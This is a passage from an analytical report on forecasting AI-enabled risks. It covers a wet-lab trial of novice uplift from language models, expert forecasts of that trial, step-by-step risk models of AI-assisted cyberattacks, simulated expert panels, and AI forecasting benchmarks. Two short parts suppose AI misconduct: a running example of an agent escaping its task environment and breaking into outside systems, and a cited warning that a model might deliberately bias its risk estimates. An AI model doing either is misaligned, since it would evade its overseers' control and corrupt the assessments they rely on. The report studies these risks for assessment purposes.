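| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the trial, five people completed all three core tasks without AI models, and four did so with them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out that models doubled the success rate.

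Other measures suggest some benefit. People with access to language models got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

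### Forecasts of the trial

Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The next table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

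| Source | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, but none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The strongest evidence of a gap was between the virologists and everyone else on success with models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. The order may be real, but a single trial is a weak basis for choosing superforecasters over virologists in future.

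The virologists' main error was overestimating the novices. They expected 30% to succeed without any models, more than four times the actual rate. They predicted that the models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, the lowest ratio of all, so they did not do worst on that narrower question.

The forecasts of success without models were not clearly wrong. If each novice had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer in a group of 76 would succeed about 9% of the time. The forecasts for the group with models were much further off. If each of the 77 people in that group had a 27% chance, four or fewer would succeed in about one in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in about 0.4% of trials.

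### Revised estimates of epidemic risk

The same panel estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

That median is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. By the time this panel answered, o3 had already matched the top team of virologists, which the earlier panel had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The new question also covered slightly more cases, because an outbreak could qualify by economic damage alone. The panels had different members, so the comparison doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. But it suggests that people may overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds, or that they find a test score less alarming once a model has achieved it and nothing terrible has followed.

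Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing other people's forecasts. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues say most forecasters revised their estimates slightly downward, but by their own count only 26 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. A small change was reasonable, since the trial covered only one route to an outbreak and a null result from nine successes is weak evidence about rare, determined attackers.

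Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts who best predicted the trial's results, based on 12 questions with known answers. This resembles Cooke's method, with the trial supplying the test questions. Their median risk estimate was 0.18%, and fell to 0.10% afterwards. But all 12 questions concerned a single trial, so someone who happened to be pessimistic about novices could have scored well on most of them.

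The range of answers also became much narrower in the second survey. Participants had received the results and one another's forecasts at the same time, so the survey cannot show how much of the agreement came from the results and how much from participants conforming to one another.

Forecasters treated the trial as relevant to the risk. When they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

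### Too slow on the test, too high on practical help

The first panel may have erred partly because it did not know how capable models already were. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the virology test, while o3 scored 43.8%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was on sale before o3, also beat the average expert, with 33.6%, but the scores were not published until April 2025. Anyone who assumed that models were still well below human level would have predicted that they would match experts later than they did, even with a sensible view of the rate of progress.

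The second panel had the opposite problem. By August 2025, when Active Site approached the institute, o3 was publicly known to have outscored 94% of virologists on a test that gives a model an expert's clear description of a problem and marks its answer. In the trial, a beginner had to notice the problem, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then carry out a good one by hand. The test did not measure whether a beginner could do these things, although the score made it natural to expect that such a model would be a great help to one.

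Novices lose some of the benefit of AI models before they enter a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them on biology tasks done at a computer. But on the virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The models may not have been the same, but the gap is large enough to suggest that novices miss much of the help a model could give.

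Hong and colleagues' records of the trial support the same conclusion. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and participants could not easily spot the errors. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

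Optimism especially hurt accuracy because success meant completing all three tasks. The share of people who complete all three can't exceed the share who complete the hardest one, and only 16% of the people with models completed the DNA assembly. A forecast of 27% for all three implied that at least 27% would complete each task. A forecaster who pictured a typical participant making steady progress could easily miss this.

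Two studies cannot establish that expert panels always expect AI to reach test scores later than it does and to provide practical help sooner than it does. Each study contributes essentially one outcome, the panels had different members, and the second panel had seen evidence that the first had not. The trial may also have understated what models can do for people with more time and practice. If so, the panel's forecasts overestimated the real danger by less than they overestimated the trial's result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Still, the contrast between the studies is a practical reason to ask panels about test scores and practical help separately, and to tell them the latest measurements of both.

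### Repeating the trial

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models by early November 2026. Active Site has said it will repeat the method. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers proposes running such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was under way. The organiser considers a lack of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

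In the meantime, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND have reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. A newer model can correct bad advice, whereas poor lab technique takes practice to improve. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, repeating the study with newer models could therefore produce a much higher success rate. But the reanalysis involved no new laboratory work, so it cannot show whether novices would succeed more often with the better advice.

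In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the novices without models learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. The low success rates on DNA assembly and virus production are evidence against it, at least for beginners with eight weeks.

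The trial gave forecasters their first base rate, and their forecasts now stay close to it. Parry and colleagues' panel expects 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts runs from 6% to 7.5%. That narrow range shows how closely the forecasters agree on a best guess, but a single repeat could land well outside it by luck. If the true rate were 7%, a group of 77 could easily produce two successes or nine, and nine would be 11.7%, which is above the panel's forecast for 2030.

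## Breaking an event into steps, with human and simulated experts

The forecasters who overestimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks in the wet-lab trial might have done better by estimating each task separately. Decomposition applies the same idea to events that have never happened. The forecaster breaks the event into a chain of steps, some of which may have past data, then estimates the chance of each step and multiplies the estimates.

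The break-in question could be split into four steps. An agent tries to reach a system outside its assigned task, gets past the barriers around it, finds a weakness in the outside system, and gets in before anyone stops it. Testers can measure the first two steps on practice networks, and security companies keep records of how common known weaknesses are. Estimating the last step depends more on judgement.

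Nuclear engineers began breaking accidents into steps because reactor meltdowns were too rare for them to estimate the probability from past cases. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts from one failure and follows its possible consequences. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of work by the organisation SaferAI, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of this kind in 1975 and partially rejected its findings in 1979. Critics disputed the study's probabilities, but the breakdown into steps was still useful because it identified seemingly minor events as the largest contributors to the risk. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed from such events.

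### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the four steps has a 50% chance. The chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If the forecaster raises each step to 60%, the result is 0.6⁴, or 13%, about double. Few people can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance for a step they have never observed, so the final estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Leaving out a step makes the estimate too high. The break-in question, for example, also requires somebody to discover the access and confirm it publicly. If that has a 50% chance, the estimate should fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. The estimate will be too low if it leaves out a route by which the event could happen. If an agent could also get in by a second, independent route with the same 6.25% chance, the chance that at least one route works is 12.1%.

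Hidden dependence between steps can cause a larger error. Suppose half of all agents are highly capable and have a 90% chance of completing each of four steps, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives 6%, but the chance that a randomly chosen agent completes all four is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or 33%. The forecaster can avoid this error by estimating each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded. The correct estimates are then 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, because an agent that has completed two steps is almost certainly one of the capable ones.

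The wet-lab trial shows the same effect in real data. Among participants with internet only, 55%, 18% and 12% completed the three core tasks. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, 1.2% would have completed all three, but 6.6% did. For participants with language models, multiplying the three rates gives 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three. The size of the gap is uncertain because only nine people completed all three tasks. Still, some participants were probably more able or persistent than others at all three tasks.

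The four-step chain gives the chance of a break-in per attempt, so a yearly forecast also needs the number of attempts per year. If each attempt has a 6.25% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 72% chance of producing at least one break-in. At 13% per attempt, that chance rises to 94%.

### From steps to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk with a formula common in other industries:

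expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The number of attempts is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. In an invented example, ten groups make 200 attempts each a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of groups and the chance of success, the figure rises to $40 million. Keeping the factors separate shows where the increase comes from, which helps a defender decide what to spend money on.

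A Bayesian network is a diagram of how these quantities depend on one another. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. In the break-in example, arrows from "agent's capability" to all four steps would represent the dependence that simple multiplication missed. When a new test result changes the estimate of capability, software can recalculate everything that depends on it. The drawback is the number of estimates required, since a yes/no step that depends on five other yes/no quantities needs a probability for each of 32 combinations.

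Because each estimate is a range, software randomly draws one value from each, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution that reflects the uncertainty in the estimates and supports statements such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage".

The sampling should keep each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert gives 60% for each of four steps and another gives 40%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 13% and 2.6%, which average 7.8%. Averaging the experts' answers at each step first gives 50% per step and a final result of 6.25%, which is lower because this method ignores that one expert is consistently more worried than the other.

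### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray's group at SaferAI and outside collaborators then applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind, they started with a baseline in which attackers got no significant help from AI, drawing on government and police data, security companies' reports and case studies. An outside expert reviewed each baseline.

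The researchers used two existing tests of AI systems to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate each factor in the model, supposing that an attacker had an AI system able to solve every task up to a given difficulty. This lets a panel estimate the effect of a system that nobody has built yet.

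Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Each expert estimated up to ten factors at five levels of AI capability, for a total of up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long.

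For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas (written descriptions of a person's job and background) and asked for the same estimates from each. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they lowered it. The simulated experts' written reasons mentioned that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way the method handles ranges. For factors such as the number of attackers, the mean of the distribution is

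(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* and *b* are the ends of the range and *m* is the most likely value. A baseline running from 10 to 90 attackers, with 20 as the most likely number, has a mean of 30. If a simulated expert keeps 20 as the most likely number but gives a range of 15 to 25, the mean falls to 20. Expected damage then drops by a third, although the best guess hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

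The researchers also account for dependence between steps only approximately. They asked for the chance of each step given success at the previous step, rather than at every earlier step. The two are equivalent only if success at one step implies success at every step before it. In the example with capable and weak agents, conditioning only on the previous step gives 28% instead of 33%. Murray and colleagues correctly note that fixing the level of AI capability removes some of the dependence, but some remains because attackers' own skills also vary.

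A more basic problem for new dangers is that the method estimates changes from a baseline. If a certain kind of attacker has never tried a certain kind of attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. Someone has to choose an absolute number instead. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that entirely novel attacks would need a different approach. Their nine models therefore cover AI assistance with familiar crimes, and don't cover a first break-in by an agent that nobody had told to attack.

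### Human and simulated experts compared

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both human and simulated experts estimated. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

These differences multiply, so if a simulated panel gives half the human panel's figure for each of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack, its total is one eighth of the human total, even if both panels agree on every probability. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated estimates of total risk may be systematically too low, but no outcome exists to show which panel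 was closer.

Both panels made errors that are easy to identify without knowing the outcome. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every capability level. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve the easier ones too.

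The panels also handled uncertainty differently. The human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI system became more capable than any existing one, which makes sense because there is less evidence about such systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern and was lowest for the systems that existed at the time. A reader who took their narrow ranges at face value would be too confident about cases that have no precedent.

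### Asking for the steps or the total

One reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued in the comments that describing the AI system to experts and asking them directly for the yearly damage would be more accurate. A chain of narrow questions can leave out large effects, such as more criminals attempting attacks if they become very profitable, or companies spending more on defence if losses mount. Unlike a formula that multiplies fixed factors, experts who estimate the total can take these reactions into account.

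SaferAI's researchers replied that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved estimates. Experts who answer a broad question may also imagine different scenarios without realising it. But the researchers conceded that their models treat the factors as independent, and that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions.

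The reader also objected to treating agreement on narrow questions as an advantage. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model built by the organiser would not show this disagreement. The objection is serious, and asking experts for both the steps and the total would be a sensible precaution. A large gap between the two would suggest that somebody had overlooked a step, a route or a dependence. SaferAI's researchers planned to make this comparison but had not yet had the time or money to pay experts for it.

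### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. (Fritz also contributed to the cyber models.) In their full procedure, five personas go through a Delphi process, and another language model instance summarises their answers between rounds. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Rerunning the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

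Some of the researchers' test questions had known answers, which were the published scores of AI agents on Cybench, BountyBench and a third security test, CyberGym. The researchers hid one score at a time and asked five personas to estimate it in a single round, using the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points from guessing the average of the other scores.

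Memorized scores probably don't explain this result. Two of the tests came out after both models' training data ended. An early version of Cybench came out before then, but the models' errors on it were roughly three to four times larger when they had to recall scores with no other information. The models' accuracy depended heavily on knowing which agent was which. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions, the correlation between estimated and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

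These questions were much easier than forecasting a new danger, because the panel could see how similar agents had done on the same test. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. The personas' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

The other questions had no known answers and came from three studies of human experts. In the first study, two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI would succeed in developing malware. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of one human panel, and Opus 4.1's panel was within 12.8 points of the same human panel.

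The second was the ransomware study. The next table shows the median estimates for the most capable hypothetical AI system after the final round.

| Quantity | No-AI baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Using Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.1 would therefore multiply the expected damage by almost 19, before accounting for the chance of success.

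The third study estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. Adding measurements from after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%, which shows that researchers can update a simulated panel with little effort. Nobody yet knows whether the update made the panel more accurate.

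All of the evidence with known answers therefore comes from predicting test scores that already existed. The comparisons with human experts test whether simulated panels resemble human ones, and they often did not on the questions furthest from existing data. Lorenz and Fritz did not test any forecast of an incident.

### Why ten personas are not ten opinions

Personas that run on the same language model share its training data and its habits, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging does little to correct these. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

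*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For ten personas with a correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of personas | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Personas on one model are never worth more than 1/ρ independent estimates, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.8, that limit is 1.25. Two different language models whose errors correlate at 0.3 would be worth about 1.5 independent estimates, which is more than a hundred of those personas would provide. Human experts also share textbooks and assumptions, so the formula applies to them too, though probably with a lower correlation.

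The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, because measuring it requires questions with known answers. But Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that personas add little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of one another's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. An organiser who saw only one model's final answers might mistake their near-unanimity for strong evidence.

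A misunderstanding in the same study shows how shared errors arise. The background material gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30%. The question was meant to be about the first figure, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000.

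Discussion then made one panel worse. The only Opus 4.1 persona that had read the question as intended first answered $575,000. After the summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, the persona lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. On GPT-5.1, the persona that had read the question as intended kept its answer and correctly identified the likely cause of the disagreement. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten personas' initial answers were within 6% of $550,000. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, which is easier to do with a simulated panel than with a human one. But they knew to look because the human experts had given a different answer, and a new question would have no human answers for comparison.

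### Open problems in AI risk modelling

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) lists the field's unsolved difficulties, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. One is that most current models assume their factors are independent, although a system good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

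The models are also static. Defenders and attackers react to each other within days during an attack and change their methods from month to month, so a model of one typical attack soon goes out of date. The no-AI baseline will also become harder to estimate as more criminals use AI routinely, because there will be fewer recent attacks without it.

The models also cover only the scenarios people thought to include, so adding up their results may give a lower limit on total risk. A lower limit can be enough to compare two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

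The hardest problem is checking the models against events. Engineers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and the models are needed before they do. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts through randomised trials. The wet-lab trial did this for one step in a biological attack, so a model could now use the success rate measured in the trial instead of a forecast, though the rest of the chain would remain untested.

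They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which safeguard reduces it most, and that may be all a decision-maker needs. The shared result is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same data or the same simulated experts.

The arguments made at the workshop for using simulated experts were mainly practical. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biology, and human panels are slow and expensive. Some participants were wary of a method with so little evidence behind it, but there was strong interest in finding out whether it could replace or supplement human panels.

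Jackson and colleagues add that a language model estimating the danger of language models may share their blind spots, and that a more capable one might deliberately bias its answers. They also warn that policymakers may distrust the estimates even if they are accurate. They recommend combining simulated panels with human oversight and testing the panels on different kinds of risk. Within that research, they prioritize comparing language models over comparing prompts, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that changing the model altered the answers more than changing the persona did.

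## Language-model forecasters on questions without precedent

Simulated experts answer from background material a researcher gives them, whereas language-model forecasters search for their own. By autumn 2026, the best of these systems were about as accurate as skilled people in public forecasting contests. Many of the contest questions had a related market price or data series, so the results don't show how well the systems would forecast a first-of-its-kind danger.

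### From search to probability

Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built one of the most accurate systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe an early version in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system first generates sub-questions and search queries. For the break-in question, it might look for agents that got out of test environments, companies that let agents use the open internet, and the time victims usually take to notice an intrusion. A search service returns current pages, and the system filters out irrelevant or outdated ones. Language models, in that version OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, then make forecasts. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

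Some questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. For these questions, Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, by nearly 0.01, which is more than half of the gap that then separated the best systems from superforecasters. The step can't be used on questions that nobody trades, because they have no market price.

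The AI company xAI tied with Cassi using a simpler method. It gave its Grok model the question, web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Elaborate designs have since improved relative to simple ones, at least in contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came second out of 96 entrants in mid-2025 but 18th out of 173 in early 2026.

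Systems make several forecasts per question because each search can turn up different evidence. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) keeps a written record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and updates it over up to ten steps. One test question came after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed, and was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025.

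All five runs started at 50%. One fell to 5% when the model judged that fewer than 1% of renaming attempts succeed, then rose to 65% when it found the presidential order and a changed label on Google Maps. In the last step, the model considered that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to update, and submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this and averaged about 64%. The name did not appear, so the average of all five runs, 57%, had a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Averaging limits the effect of one bad search, but it also limits the effect of a run that is alone in finding the decisive fact.

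### Starting points without a base rate

When a search finds no base rate, a model may start from a general rule about change. Metaculus gives all its own bots nearly the same instructions, which tell the model to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions add that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for ordinary questions, and 67% of the yes/no questions in the early 2026 contest came out no. For a new danger, following it amounts to using all forecasting questions as the reference class, which lowers the estimate even if the technology in question is changing fast.

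A system can also reason from general knowledge about what would have to happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial system from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes, it answered 7%, a forecast nobody can score until 2040. The system cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the time needed for trials and approval, people's reluctance to take a regular preventive for a mild illness, and the lack of national figures on colds. This is decomposition, but the explanation gave no probability for any of the four obstacles, so a reader cannot check how they combine to make 7%.

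BLF makes its starting point explicit. If a prediction market covers the question, the prompt includes the price as an anchor. If the question comes from a data series, the prompt includes how often questions of that type have come out yes. When neither is available, as in the WorldAtlas example, the starting point is 50%.

Starting at 50% is a neutral way to record a lack of information, but it can be a bad prior for a rare event. Suppose a search finds evidence that multiplies the odds of a break-in by four. A forecaster who started at 50% would now say 80%, while one who started at 3% would say 11%. In BLF's standard version, the language model skips this calculation and writes a new probability after each search. A stricter version multiplied the odds, using the language model's ratings of the evidence. On 80 questions, the stricter version's best Brier score was 0.117, compared with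 0.088 for the standard version and 0.136 for the starting points alone (lower is better). The standard version was more accurate, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the answer comes from the starting point.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain how ForecastBench works. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

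In October 2025, superforecasters led ForecastBench with a score of 0.081, while the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was at the top. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's entry, the figure was 14%. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, and the institute cautions that many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with machines being better.

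The human forecasters and the current systems never answered the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment for question difficulty to compare them with the current systems. For market questions, it compares each forecaster's predictions with the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used published data to compare how far superforecasters and Cassi's system each beat market prices. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have closed, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, a difference of 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the data cannot show which was better. The comparison would also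 shift if market prices became more or less accurate between 2024 and 2026, even if neither side's skill changed.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and earlier randomised trials found that teams did better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism is fair. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early November.

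Early rankings can also reverse. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By April, three had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions closed, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The lead looked more durable by July, when 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

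### Professionals against bots

The professionals in Metaculus's contests worked under better conditions than ForecastBench's superforecasters. In early 2026, ten of them had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus combined their answers and compared the result with that of a team of the ten best bots, chosen using other questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

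If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *p* is the professionals'. If the bots forecast 50% and the professionals forecast 60%, the bots score −18. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
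| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The professionals won all four contests through mid-2025, although their lead in late 2024 could have been luck. By early 2026, the lead had almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the true answer a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% lower. Nine of the ten professionals still individually did better than every bot. The 2026 result does not support Good Judgment's argument against parity, which cited the professionals' large earlier lead.

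On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to the public, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on the system and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, but now considers AI systems close to human performance.

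### How novel market questions are

The Forecasting Research Institute regards market questions as a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions. Language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. The institute thinks market questions often need judgement about "novel, one-off events", so it considered Cassi's lead on them significant.

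Good Judgment replies that many market questions are really dataset questions. It cites two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters have years of data on both goals and temperatures. Good Judgment says that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with sparse data, and that ForecastBench lacks such questions.

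That goes a little too far, because nobody has ever set foot on Mars. But Dominus found that about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider them nearly settled. More importantly, even a question about an unprecedented event comes with a price or crowd forecast that reflects other people's judgement, whereas the break-in question might have neither.

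Telling the Future argues that judgement matters less in forecasting than it used to seem. People often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas a machine can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. Fast research would also help with a new danger by finding scattered reports of near misses, but it cannot supply past frequencies where none exist.

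### Copying the market price

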